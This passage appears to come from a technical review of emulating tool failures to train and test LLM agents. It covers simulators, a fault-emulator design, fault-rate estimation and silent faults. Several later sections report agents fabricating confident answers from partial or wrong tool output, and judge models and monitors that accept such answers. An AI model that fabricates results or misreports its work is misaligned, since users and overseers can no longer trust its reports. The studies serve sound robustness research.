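*Gecko* comes closest to keeping a full state. Its rules check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right names, types and ranges. A language model then checks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool requires a stock symbol. In a test, the rules caught every error of form, and the language models caught 63 to 71% of the errors of meaning. Neither step rejected a correct call.

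If the tool call passes, a model writes the response from the tool's schema and the current state. A second model call takes the old state, the tool call and this response, and generates the new state. For example, when an agent removes one apple from a cart of three, the new state lists two. At the end, a judge model checks the final state and the tool responses against the task's checklist.

The order of these steps is a weakness. The response comes before the new state, so a wrong response can be stored as fact, and later responses would then be consistent with the error. The prompt also includes an instruction to invent realistic data when an agent asks for something missing from the state. A mistyped order number could therefore return a plausible order where a real shop would return an error.

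The stored state seems to help. *Gecko* gives an agent up to three retries in simulation, then passes a successful plan to an agent that uses the real tools. On a set of multi-turn tasks, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.0% to 72.0%. Accuracy was 68.0% without the state, and the same when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini maintained it. A version that put all the system's functions into one prompt scored 58.0%, below GPT-4o without simulation. These experiments tested planning before real calls, so they don't show what the state would contribute to training.

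The judge correctly labelled fewer successful attempts when a model emulated the tools (91.3%) than when the tools were real (96.7%). It correctly labelled 87.5% of failed attempts in both cases, so it mislabelled about one in eight failures as successes.

For airline and retail tasks, *Gecko* runs read-only tools against the benchmark's real database and simulates only the calls that change something. This keeps the emulator from inventing flights or customers, but a simulated refund never reaches the real database, so a real `get_balance` would still return the stale balance of 12.00. To avoid this, the harness would have to apply the simulated changes to each real record before returning it.

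ToolEnv covers far more tools, with 50,011 interfaces in its library. Rules check each call and sometimes inject an error such as a rate limit or a network failure. A cache answers calls that match a stored one. For other valid calls, a 14-billion-parameter model writes the response. Yue and colleagues trained it on 241,949 call-response pairs, which they describe as real-world data, but 10,000 of these pairs come from Simia, where language models wrote the tool responses.

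ToolEnv's division of labour lets the developer control explicit faults. Yue and colleagues set the error rate to 5% when generating example transcripts for the agent's initial training. The finished transcripts contain 3.54 tool calls on average, so if the rate applies independently to each call, about one attempt in six would include an injected error. The rules add no silent faults. The prompt also allows the emulator to return errors of its own, so a harness would need to label the injected errors to distinguish them from the emulator's.

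The success rate of Yue and colleagues' 4B agent on ToolBench rose from 31.9% to 49.7% after reinforcement learning in ToolEnv. They did not train an agent without injected errors, so the result does not show whether the errors contributed to the gain.

Lu and colleagues replay recorded outputs wherever they can. Their language model writes a new response only when a call differs from a recording in a minor detail. For instance, if an agent asks for CSV and the recording contains JSON, the model rewrites the recorded data as CSV.

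Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. If rejected calls are included, only about half of all calls returned a real output. The system thus replaces invented responses with unwarranted errors, which are also accidental faults.

Lu and colleagues also have to keep the simulated facts consistent with the stored answer to each task. A weather tool, for example, may have returned different temperatures on different days, so their search ranks recordings from the task's own solution first. This could leak the answer, so they compared successful and failed attempts. In successful attempts, 75.8% of calls exactly matched the recorded solution, while in failed attempts 66.8% of calls differed from it in a major way. They take this as evidence that wrong calls don't receive the right answers. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out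 leaks through calls that are nearly right.

The system covers only tools without memory, but training with it still raised a 4B agent's score on the retail part of τ²-Bench, where tools change a database, from 0.491 to 0.627. The telecom score rose only from 0.189 to 0.204. An agent can evidently learn some useful skills from tools without memory, but it cannot use them to practise checking whether a write took effect.

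### An algorithm for a hybrid fault emulator

None of these systems runs code to compute the state after a write. A fault emulator needs such code because it must have the correct response before it can deviate from it in a controlled way. The following design combines the useful parts of these systems. Code computes the correct state, a fault plan specifies how the response should deviate from it, and a language model only writes the text.

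1. **Check the call.** The harness compares the call with the tool's schema. An invalid call gets the normal error and changes nothing.
2. **Compute the truth.** Code runs the call on a copy of the store, $(s', c) = T(s_t, a_t)$, where $c$ is the content of the correct response. The harness supplies the time and any new record numbers.
3. **Look up the fault.** The fault plan, which the developer fixes before the attempt, gives an entry $z$ for this call or none. An entry specifies which changes take effect, what the agent receives, and how long the fault lasts.
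4. **Update the store.** The harness writes $s_{t+1} = k_z(s_t, s')$. Without a fault, this is $s'$. If the call fails before writing anything, it is $s_t$.
5. **Choose the content.** The harness computes $c' = g_z(c)$, the content that the agent will receive. Without a fault, $c' = c$.
6. **Write the response.** The emulator produces $o_t \sim p_\phi(o \mid d, a_t, c', m_t)$, where $d$ is the documentation and $m_t$ is the record of what the agent has received so far. It does not see the true state or the task's solution.
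7. **Check the response.** A program compares the fields of $o_t$ with $c'$. After a mismatch the emulator tries again, and after several mismatches the harness uses a fixed template.
8. **Keep both versions.** The store records $s_{t+1}$ and $c$ as the truth, and $o_t$ and $z$ as what the agent received and why.

In the example of the order that returns 38.00 instead of 48.00, the code reads the correct amount, and the plan subtracts 10 on the first call only. The emulator receives 38.00 and writes a record in which the kettle's price is also 38.00. If the agent makes the call again, the plan has no further entry, so the content is 48.00. The emulator may still repeat the earlier amount, but the check in step 7 would catch it. For a persistent fault, the plan keeps subtracting 10, and $m_t$ helps the emulator keep the other details of the false record the same.

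The plan should identify calls by tool and occurrence, such as the first `issue_refund`, rather than by position in the conversation. The same fault will then occur in eight attempts at the same task, even if they reach it at different steps. Each attempt also needs a fresh copy of the starting state, which *Gecko* already provides for its retries. Otherwise, a refund from one attempt could appear in the next.

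If code already computes the state and the correct content, `get_balance` doesn't need a language model, since a template can insert the number. A model is useful when the response contains free text, such as a customer's email or a support note, or when a false value has to fit into a long record. Using a model also saves the developer from writing a template for every tool.

The main drawback is the need for code, even when a language model writes it. But the developer can test that code once instead of trusting a new prediction on every call. Where writing code is impractical, a model could propose changes to the state in the format of Liu and colleagues, with rules to reject impossible ones. Their results suggest that many wrong updates would still get through, so tasks that use tools emulated this way are poor candidates for a reward based on the final state.

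### Partial writes and lost confirmations

Separating what a call does from what the agent receives matters most when the call fails partway. After a timeout, the refund may have been completed or not made at all. In a partial write, the service makes only some of its changes. The table shows five outcomes of the first call to `issue_refund(8841, 48.00)`, starting from a balance of 12.00.

| Outcome | Balance | Order marked as refunded | Agent receives | Right course of action |
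|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean call | 60.00 | Yes | Confirmation | Tell the customer |
| Timeout before the write | 12.00 | No | Timeout | Check, then repeat |
| Timeout after the write | 60.00 | Yes | Timeout | Check, then tell the customer |
| False confirmation | 12.00 | No | Confirmation | Check, then repeat |
| Partial write | 12.00 | Yes | Timeout | Check, then repeat |

If every timeout in training occurs before the write, retrying immediately always works, and the agent has no reason to check first whether the write went through. ToolEnv has no store, so it cannot distinguish a timeout before the write from one after it. A fault plan can include both cases for the same task, ideally in proportions taken from the real service's logs.

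A stored state also lets the harness score the result. The shop's refund tool pays every valid request, even for an order already marked as refunded, so an agent that repeats a refund after a lost confirmation leaves a balance of 108.00 and two payments in the ledger. The second call returns an ordinary confirmation, but a program can detect from the stored state that the customer received 48 dollars too much.

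A stricter tool would reject a refund for an order already marked as refunded. Repeating the call after a lost confirmation would then do no harm, but the partial write in the table would be harder to fix. The agent would see a balance of 12.00 and repeat the refund, and the tool would reject it. The agent could not complete the task with the shop's three tools unless a retry also made the missing change. Even the stricter tool would pay twice if the service added the money but failed to mark the order and the agent requested a second refund. The agent could confirm the first payment only by checking the balance.

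The fault plan should produce a partial write only where a real service could. A database can usually group several changes so that all of them take effect or none do. Partial writes are more plausible when a call changes two separate systems, such as a payment service and the shop's order database. The code for `issue_refund` should therefore group the changes that must take effect together, and the plan should choose which groups succeed.

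Some payment services use an idempotency key, a label that the client sends with a request and reuses when it retries. The service recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again. An emulated tool that is documented as doing this has to keep the keys in its store. Otherwise, an agent that retries correctly will appear to have paid twice.

A write can also take effect late. Suppose the refund times out, the balance is still 12.00 at the next check, and the refund goes through two calls later. The store can represent this as a pending change with a set time. An emulator working from the conversation alone could not do this reliably. An agent that checks once and retries would pay twice, even though checking first works in simpler cases. The task therefore needs to give the agent another way to find out, such as a tool that reports whether a payment is still pending.

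## How closely emulated faults match real ones

A fault plan can make a refund time out before or after the payment goes through. The developer still has to decide the wording of the timeout message, which calls time out, and how often. An emulator can get one right and the others badly wrong. For example, it might copy a payment service's timeout message word for word but return it on every third call, although the real service times out once in a hundred calls and only on large refunds.

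### Wording, conditions and frequency

Let $x$ be a call together with the state of the service when the call arrives, $f$ the kind of outcome (a correct response, a timeout, a rate limit and so on), and $o$ the text of the response. For the real service,

$$p(x, f, o) = p(x)\,p(f \mid x)\,p(o \mid f, x).$$

$p(o \mid f, x)$ describes the wording of each kind of response, and $p(f \mid x)$ describes the conditions under which each kind occurs. A fault's frequency is its share of all calls, $p(f) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(f \mid x)$. Since $p(x)$ depends on which calls the agent makes, two agents can meet the same fault at different rates on the same service.

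To check whether emulated errors are worded like real ones, a developer can give the emulator the calls behind real failures, specify the kind of fault, and compare its output with the original errors. Comparing the parts that affect what an agent does next, such as the error code, the field names and any advice on retrying, is more useful than requiring an exact match, which the failed calls in EnvSimBench showed is too strict. The developer can also train a classifier to tell real errors from emulated ones and see whether it beats chance on new examples.

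To check whether the emulator fails under the same conditions as the real tool, the developer replays recorded calls from the same starting state and counts how often the two agree on success or failure. The developer needs to count the two kinds of disagreement separately, because rejecting a call that the real tool accepts creates an unplanned explicit fault, while accepting a call that the real tool rejects creates a silent one.

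Comparing how often faults occur requires a representative sample of calls, including successful ones. The usual distance between two distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences, is misleading here because failures are rare. An emulator that never fails is only 0.02 away from a service that fails on 2% of calls. Comparing the overall failure rate and the mix of failures separately works better. Rare faults also require large samples, since a fault that occurs in 0.2% of calls appears only about twice in a thousand.

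### A comparison with a live server

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the wording and conditions of emulated faults with those of real ones on Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. They needed simulated tools because the real ones are tied to private accounts. Annotators first wrote valid calls and ran them on the live server. A language model then altered these calls to make them invalid, for example by omitting a required field or combining contradictory parameters, and the pipeline ran those too. A language model used the recorded responses to write Python code that imitates each tool. The baseline was a simulation based only on the tools' documentation.

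The test covered all 14 Lark tools with 50 recorded calls, 25 successful and 25 failed. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the account's state before each call so that a simulator would not fail just because a user was missing from its data. A language model judged whether each response did what the tool was supposed to do. Checking a status flag would not have been enough, because a real server can report success in the outer layer of a response and put an error code inside.

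| Measure | Documentation only | Code based on recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that also succeeded in simulation | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also failed in simulation | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| F1 score for predicting success | 53.3% | 93.8% |
| Text similarity, TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Text similarity, ROUGE | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Text similarity, BLEU | 0.23 | 0.74 |
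| Text similarity, METEOR | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The baseline rejected 13 calls that had worked on the real server and accepted eight that the server had rejected. Wang and colleagues attribute the 13 wrong rejections to constraints the baseline made up. Its error messages were generic templates, whereas the server returned specific codes in a nested format. TF-IDF gives extra weight to unusual words, so it is the score most sensitive to missing codes.

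The similarity scores are averages over all 50 calls, so they don't isolate the wording of errors. A simulator that reports success where the server reported an error will also get a low similarity score. The failed calls were all invalid requests, with no outages or timeouts, so the test measures how well a simulator reproduces proper error handling. It also doesn't show how often errors occur, because Wang and colleagues chose the even split between successes and failures.

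The better simulator is program code. Its score suggests that recorded responses contain a lot that documentation leaves out, but a language model that writes each response from the same records might do better or worse.

### How much the wording matters to an agent

An emulator working from documentation would be unlikely to produce some of the error messages that real tools return. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), a benchmark for tools that use the MCP standard, lists messages from its own failed calls. One search tool failed with status code 432, which is not a standard HTTP code. Another returned "Separator is found, but chunk is longer than limit".

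Such details matter only for some kinds of failure. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, replayed tasks up to a certain tool call, made that call fail, and let the agent continue from the same saved state with different error texts. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure. The agents could act only through the task's own tools.

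When the agent's own call was wrong, for example because it lacked a required field, the wording of the error message changed the recovery rate by at most four percentage points compared with the bare message "Operation failed." The wording made a large difference for two failures that the agent's call did not cause. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent recovered.

| Text of the error | Expired credentials | Rate limit |
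|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 | 59 |
| The cause alone | 82 | 5 |
| The cause and a step copied from a real server | 45 | 6 |
| The cause and the name of the tool to call | 84 | 88 |

The real step for expired credentials was a terminal command, which these agents could not run. This step reduced GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate from 75% to 6%, although the agent had a login tool that would have solved the problem. The real step for rate limits was GitHub's "Wait before retrying."

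A generic error template could lead a developer to overestimate how well agents handle rate limits. In the rate-limit tests, agents recovered in most trials when the message was "Operation failed.", but almost always gave up when the text resembled that of a real server. Training with the generic message would also give them little practice with the text that makes them stop. However, these results come from testing finished models, so they don't show how much training with realistic text would help. The scenarios also favour an immediate retry, because the second call always succeeded without a wait. An agent that has no way to wait could reasonably stop and tell the user.

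Emulators can also give more helpful error messages than real servers often do. Li and colleagues credited part of their agent's improvement to o4-mini's descriptive error messages. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 popular MCP servers, and only 949 included a next step. Of the 30 next steps for rate limits, 20 were instructions to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat. An agent trained with detailed advice may come to depend on it.

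Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, found similar gaps in 21 failures that he caused on ten live servers. No response contained a complete corrected request, a waiting time, or a statement of whether repeating the call was safe. Three of the responses were not marked as errors, so an emulator that always sets the error flag would get them wrong. Mehan avoided overloading the servers, so his sample has no rate limits or timeouts, the failures most likely to come with a waiting time.

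### Recovery without practice on runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that an agent can improve at handling faults it did not encounter in training. They first released their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, in May 2026 under the title *When Simulation Lies*. It applies 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks. They tested 21 models on it, all with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters except OpenAI's o4-mini.

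Typos and paraphrases reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and decoy tools usually reduced it by 10 to 20. Misleading tool names and descriptions reduced it by about 40 points, and runtime errors by about 30. Misleading names and descriptions affect how the agent chooses a tool before it makes a call, so only the runtime errors concern tool responses. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to runtime errors, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

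Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an existing reinforcement learning setup that uses GRPO, but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean tasks with versions that had typos, decoy tools or misleading metadata. They deliberately left out runtime errors. The table compares the resulting model with the model before reinforcement learning and with one trained on the clean tasks. The middle column is the accuracy on clean tasks minus the published drop.

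| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy on clean tasks | Accuracy with runtime errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| Trained on disturbed tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points after training on clean tasks and by 23.1 points after training on disturbed tasks, a drop about 27% smaller. The original model lost 23.7 points, so clean training had made it more fragile, and training on disturbed tasks mostly avoided that damage. Accuracy under runtime errors was only about four points higher after training on disturbed tasks than in the original model.

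Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. After a runtime error, the model trained on clean tasks gave up without another call in 380 of 1,194 cases, while the model trained on disturbed tasks did so in about 240. The second model made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, but failed less often overall.

An agent can therefore learn to keep trying without seeing accurate runtime errors, or any at all. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about skills that depend on the particular fault, because its harness gives full credit for a simple retry even after a message about invalid credentials, when a real service would reject that retry. An agent gets no extra credit for logging in again, waiting, or checking whether a payment went through.

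A further experiment suggests that agents handle a disturbance better when they have trained on that kind of disturbance. Training without misleading metadata raised accuracy on tasks with misleading metadata from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included it raised accuracy to 30.3%. The experiment tested only metadata, but something similar may well hold for tool responses. Roughly emulated faults are probably enough to teach persistence, while faults that call for a specific response need realistic wording and conditions.

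### Evidence that a fault exists

Zhou and colleagues tie each disturbance to a GitHub issue or a published study. They rechecked the issues and replaced two that did not match. An issue shows that a fault occurred at least once, which is a good reason to include it in a test, but not how often it occurs. Some of the remaining issues match only loosely. Three of the six cited for runtime errors concern Ollama or vLLM, which run language models, rather than the tools that an agent calls.

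Larger collections of reports also don't show how often each fault occurs. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, sorted 833 discussions of faults into 27 subcategories, one of which includes servers that report success after a tool has failed. They chose the repositories with the most fault reports to find a variety of faults, not to estimate prevalence. They also surveyed 55 developers, who had encountered 20 of the 27 subcategories on average. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, built another taxonomy from 407 issues and also surveyed practitioners. Such surveys don't measure frequency either, because a developer who has seen a fault once counts the same as one who sees it every day.

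Studies that run servers also have a selection problem. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), most published servers cannot simply be launched, so researchers tend to pick popular ones or those they can get working. In the largest effort it cites, researchers collected 64,611 servers and could run 37,288 after automated repairs. Failure rates from such a sample would probably underestimate how often the servers that nobody repaired fail.

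These sources can supply fault types and, in the case of Xu and Wu's collection, real wording. None of them reports what share of agents' calls in production have faults, so a developer has to get the rates elsewhere or guess. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Lewandowska describes faults with a list of types, a probability for each type, and an overall injection rate. The main experiment injects faults into 30% of calls, a rate that isn't based on production logs. The rate has a large effect on the results. GPT-4 Turbo completed 84.5% of tasks without faults, 78.2% with faults on 10% of calls, and 58.7% with faults on 50% of calls.

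### Estimating fault rates from logs

A developer with access to a service's logs can estimate how often calls fail instead of guessing. The logs must include successful calls, because the failure rate can't be calculated from errors alone. They should also record each call's tool, arguments, time and full response.

1. Classify the outcome of each call. Status codes settle many cases, and a language model can sort the rest from the text, with a person checking a sample. The classifier has to read the whole response to find errors inside responses marked as successful.
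2. Set aside the agent's own mistakes, such as a call to `issue_refund` with no amount. The check of the call handles these, not the fault plan.
3. Estimate a rate for each tool and fault. If tool $t$ received $N_t$ valid calls and $n_{t,f}$ of them ended in fault $f$, a reasonable estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{t,f} = \frac{n_{t,f} + m\,\bar{p}_f}{N_t + m},$$

where $\bar{p}_f$ is the rate of that fault across similar tools, and $m$ sets how many calls' worth of weight it gets. Suppose the log has 200 calls to `issue_refund` and no timeouts, while similar tools time out on 1% of calls. With $m = 100$, the estimate is 1/300, or about 0.33%.

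4. Split the rates by condition where there is enough data. Useful conditions include the size of the request, whether the call writes anything, and whether the previous call failed.
5. Sample a fault plan from these rates before each group of attempts, and use the same plan for the whole group so that the GRPO comparison stays fair.
6. Give the emulator a few real responses for the chosen tool and fault, without private data, and have it adapt them to the current call. Keep other real responses aside for testing the wording.

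Real failures often come in runs, as during an outage, so the chance that a call fails depends partly on whether the previous call failed. Suppose 2% of all calls fail, but 60% of the calls that follow a failure also fail. If the harness sampled each fault independently at 2%, an immediate retry would succeed 98% of the time, and the agent would learn to rely on immediate retries. The harness can reproduce the runs and keep the overall rate at 2% by failing about 0.8% of calls that follow a success and 60% of calls that follow a failure.

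### Training with more faults than production has

At a fault rate of 2%, a thousand calls contain only about 20 faults, so a developer may want more of them in training. The table gives an illustrative case in which the developer raises the rate to 30% in training. $p$ is each outcome's share of calls in production, and $q$ is its share in training.

| Outcome | Production, $p$ | Training, $q$ | Weight, $p/q$ |
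|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 98% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Rate limit | 0.6% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Server error | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02 |

The weights convert results from training into an estimate for production. For a reward $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[R] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(f \mid x)}{q(f \mid x)}\,R\right].$$

Suppose each task needs one call, and the agent completes 95% of tasks after a correct response and 50% after a fault. Its success rate in training is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 50% = 81.5%. The weighted estimate for production is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 94.1%. The correction works only if every kind of fault that occurs in production also occurs in training, and if the emulated faults, including their wording, affect the agent as real ones would.

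In longer tasks, the weights of the individual calls multiply. At the training fault rate, only 2.8% of ten-call attempts would have no faults, but each of these would get a weight of about 29, and together they would make up 82% of the total weight. An estimate from 1,000 attempts would therefore be about as precise as one from 42 unweighted attempts.

Setting the mix by attempt is more efficient. At the production rate, about 82% of ten-call attempts have no faults. The developer could make half of the training attempts fault-free and draw the other half from production-like plans with at least one fault. The weights would be 1.63 for the fault-free attempts and 0.37 for the rest, and 1,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 713 unweighted ones.

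The same weights can go into the training objective. With GRPO, the developer has to apply them to the advantages rather than the rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any weight shared by every reward in a group.

Full weighting makes the objective match production but removes most of the extra emphasis on faults. In the single-call example, a correct response counts on average 21 times as much as a fault. The agent still benefits from more varied examples of each fault, but these examples have little influence on its behaviour.

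Without weights, the agent may learn to expect too many faults. Suppose a confirmation lacks a reference number after 80% of failed refunds and 5% of successful ones. If 30% of refunds fail, a missing number means an 87% chance of failure. If 2% fail, the chance is only 25%. An agent trained at the higher rate would assume too quickly that a refund had failed, and if it retried without checking, it would often pay twice. As a compromise, the developer can raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by testing the agent at production fault rates.

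### What logs leave out

A log usually records a silent fault as a success. In the example of the order that returned 38.00 instead of 48.00, nothing in the response would lead a classifier to mark it as wrong. The estimated rate would be close to zero however common these faults were, so the developer has to find them through separate audits that compare responses with a trusted source.

Rare faults may not appear in a log at all. If a log contains 200 calls and no partial writes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which would be far too high to ignore for a payment tool. Issue reports can show that a fault is possible even when the log has no example. The developer can then give the fault a small rate in the fault plan and test whether the results change much when that rate is higher.

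Logs also depend on the agent that made the calls. Suppose a service accepts 60 calls a minute and the old agent made 100. The log would show rate-limit errors on 40% of calls, but a new agent that makes 30 calls a minute would never get one. The emulated service should therefore count calls to decide when to return these errors, rather than drawing them at random. Similarly, an agent that calls a service ten times during an outage leaves ten failures in the log, while one that waits longer between calls might leave only one.

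Some of the missing information is what would have happened if the agent had tried again. In Xu and Wu's trials, agents that received "Wait before retrying." ended their turn without a repair 94% of the time. A log from such agents would contain few retries, so it could not show how soon the service starts accepting calls again. The developer can measure this with a simple program that repeats read-only calls at set intervals after a failure. For calls that write, a test account is safer, though its limits may differ from a real customer's.

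## Emulating responses that look right and are wrong

Silent faults rarely show up in logs, so a developer who wants to train an agent on these faults has to design them. A good starting point is the ways real tools return misleading results without an error.

### Six kinds of silent fault

The table below adds two tools to the refund shop. `list_orders` searches a customer's orders, and `get_payment` returns the payment service's own record of an order, including any refunds. The customer paid 48.00 for her kettle, and her balance starts at 12.00.

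| Kind of fault | What the agent receives | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | `get_order(8841)` returns 38.00 | `get_payment` returns 48.00 |
| Right value, wrong entity | `get_order(8841)` returns 31.50, the amount paid for order 8814 | `get_payment` returns 48.00 |
| Stale data | `get_balance` returns 12.00 after the refund has gone through | `get_payment` lists the refund |
| Truncated list | `list_orders` returns "10 orders found" when there are 14, and the kettle is not among the ten | `get_order(8841)` finds the order |
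| Omitted search limit | `list_orders` returns "no kettle found" after searching only the last 90 days | `get_order(8841)` finds the order |
| False success | `issue_refund` returns a confirmation, but no money moves | `get_balance` returns 12.00, and `get_payment` lists no refund |

Checking whether a value is plausible would catch none of these faults, since 31.50 is a reasonable price for a kettle. The stale balance and the false confirmation also look identical at first, because in both cases the agent sees a confirmation followed by a balance of 12.00. It needs the payment record to tell whether repeating the refund would pay the customer twice.

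### Silent faults in real tools

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) documents several of these faults in a working research assistant for a historical archive. The output of a search for documents from 1920 began with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. The output of a text search read "Searched the FULL text", although the search had stopped after a million characters. Documents and page scans were numbered separately, but the numbers overlapped almost completely, and an agent once cited a document's number as a scan number, which pointed to an unrelated item. In each case the tool worked correctly, and the fault was in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's result into text for the agent.

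To measure the effect, Jeffries gave three recent models two versions of the same tool results, one with the misleading wording and one that included the missing information. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 120 answers that contained a false or unsupported claim.

| Missing information | Misleading wording | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool searched | 100 | 8 |
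| How many documents matched | 62 | 0 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100 | 20 |
| Which numbering system a number belonged to | 100 | 94 |

Better wording hardly helped with the numbering systems. The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. With the complete wording, only seven of 120 answers correctly said that the scan number was missing. The error rates are probably higher than they would be in practice, because Jeffries picked cases known to cause trouble and the agents could not make further calls. The complete wording also included instructions on how to use the information, so the improvement doesn't come from disclosure alone.

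The misleading wording also fooled models that checked the answers. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search limits, totals and estimates, and asked three models whether the tool output supported each one. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 checks with the misleading wording and rejected them in all 90 with the complete wording.

A further test used 46 false answers that agents had written. Models accepted 96% of them when asked whether the output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When the models were also given the missing facts, they accepted 61% on the first question and none on the second. A model that assigns rewards from the transcript alone would therefore often reward an agent for believing a silent fault. To avoid this, it needs the true facts and has to judge the answer against them.

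*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, from 198 test cases covering 15 databases and other resources. Of these, 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects an API to the agent. Missing data or fields accounted for 38 occurrences. For example, one wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped the field that shows which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification. Problems with search, filtering or ranking accounted for 20 occurrences, and poor error handling or false reports of success for four.

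The audit is good evidence that such failures occur across many services, but 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate, because the test cases targeted likely failures that a language model had proposed from documentation and bug reports. Some of the 91 are also not faults in the sense used here. For instance, Singh and colleagues count analysis features that a database offers on its website but not through its API, which limits the agent without any tool returning a wrong response.

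### How agents respond

In an early study, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. They did much worse on these problems than they did without a calculator.

Newer models have the same weakness in longer tasks. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault. A fault is either explicit or silent, and it affects either the first call to a tool or every call. Every model receives the same faulty responses, which are fixed in advance. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when no route exists. The table gives the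 average recovery rate of nine models, in percent, when their prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| Fault | On the first call only | On every call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81 | 38 |
| Silent | 28 | 18 |

Agents recovered from only about a quarter of the silent faults on a first call, even though repeating the call would have cleared them. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with no fault and only about 6% of tasks with a silent fault. Dip and colleagues found a flaw in ToolMaze's harness that may have made some of its scores too low. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept them all in the history, so the agent had no sign that the others had not run.

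Tao and Yin (2026) studied data analysis in *When Tools Silently Lie*, using a benchmark called ToxicBench. A program runs the requested tool on a small table, then changes the result before the agent sees it. In one task, the treatment group had changed by −0.145, but the agent received that number for the control group. The original table stays intact, so the agent can always go back to it.

On 118 tasks, agents built on a GPT model with three frameworks answered correctly 92 to 99% of the time without faults and 59 to 67% of the time with them. These figures understate the effect, because only 74 to 86% of the runs in the faulty condition delivered a changed result. Success also depended on the model, ranging from 32 to 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 68 to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a smaller set of numerical tasks with faults.

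*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested explicit and silent faults on real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs with faults, four agents answered correctly in 19 to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and confidently gave wrong or unsupported answers in 6 to 26%. Partial data had the highest fabrication rate, at 38%. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had.

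Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the content of the faulty response and kept the task, the tool and the timing the same.

| Response | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Reported failure or gave no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Explicit denial | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

This is the clearest evidence that plausible content causes the problem. In 91% of runs where a result was incomplete or malformed, agents retried the call at most once. However, every retry would have returned the same fault, so the agents would have needed another source.

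### Prompts, second attempts and monitors

All the improvements measured in these studies come from changing the prompt, rerunning the agent or adding a monitor. These methods don't change the agent's weights, so the results don't show what training on silent faults would achieve. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Change | Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer that the tool may be wrong | Broken calculator, GPT-3.5 | Correct answers | 46 | 81 |
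| Warning with advice on recovery | ToolMaze, silent fault on the first call, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed tasks | 7 | 43 |
| Second attempt | ToxicBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct answers | 89 | 100 |
| Instruction not to invent data | Partial data, four agents | Fabricated answers | 38 | 40 |
| Monitor | Partial data, four agents | Fabricated answers | 38 | 32 |

The warning in ToolMaze helped because it gave the agent a reason to doubt a normal-looking response. An instruction not to invent data doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything is missing. The monitor in Kaynar and colleagues' study had a similar problem because it began supervising only after an explicit error. In 224 of 324 runs with the partial-data fault, it never stepped in. It could still reject a final answer that didn't match the tool outputs, but a total computed from only half the rows does match them.

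A second attempt worked well in ToxicBench because the fault occurred only once, so the retry could read correct data. An instruction to verify the first answer reached only 90% by automatic scoring. However, in a sample of 20 tasks, human graders marked every verified answer as correct, while the automatic scorer had accepted 80%, so the instruction may work as well as a plain retry. Both methods took about twice as long as a single attempt.

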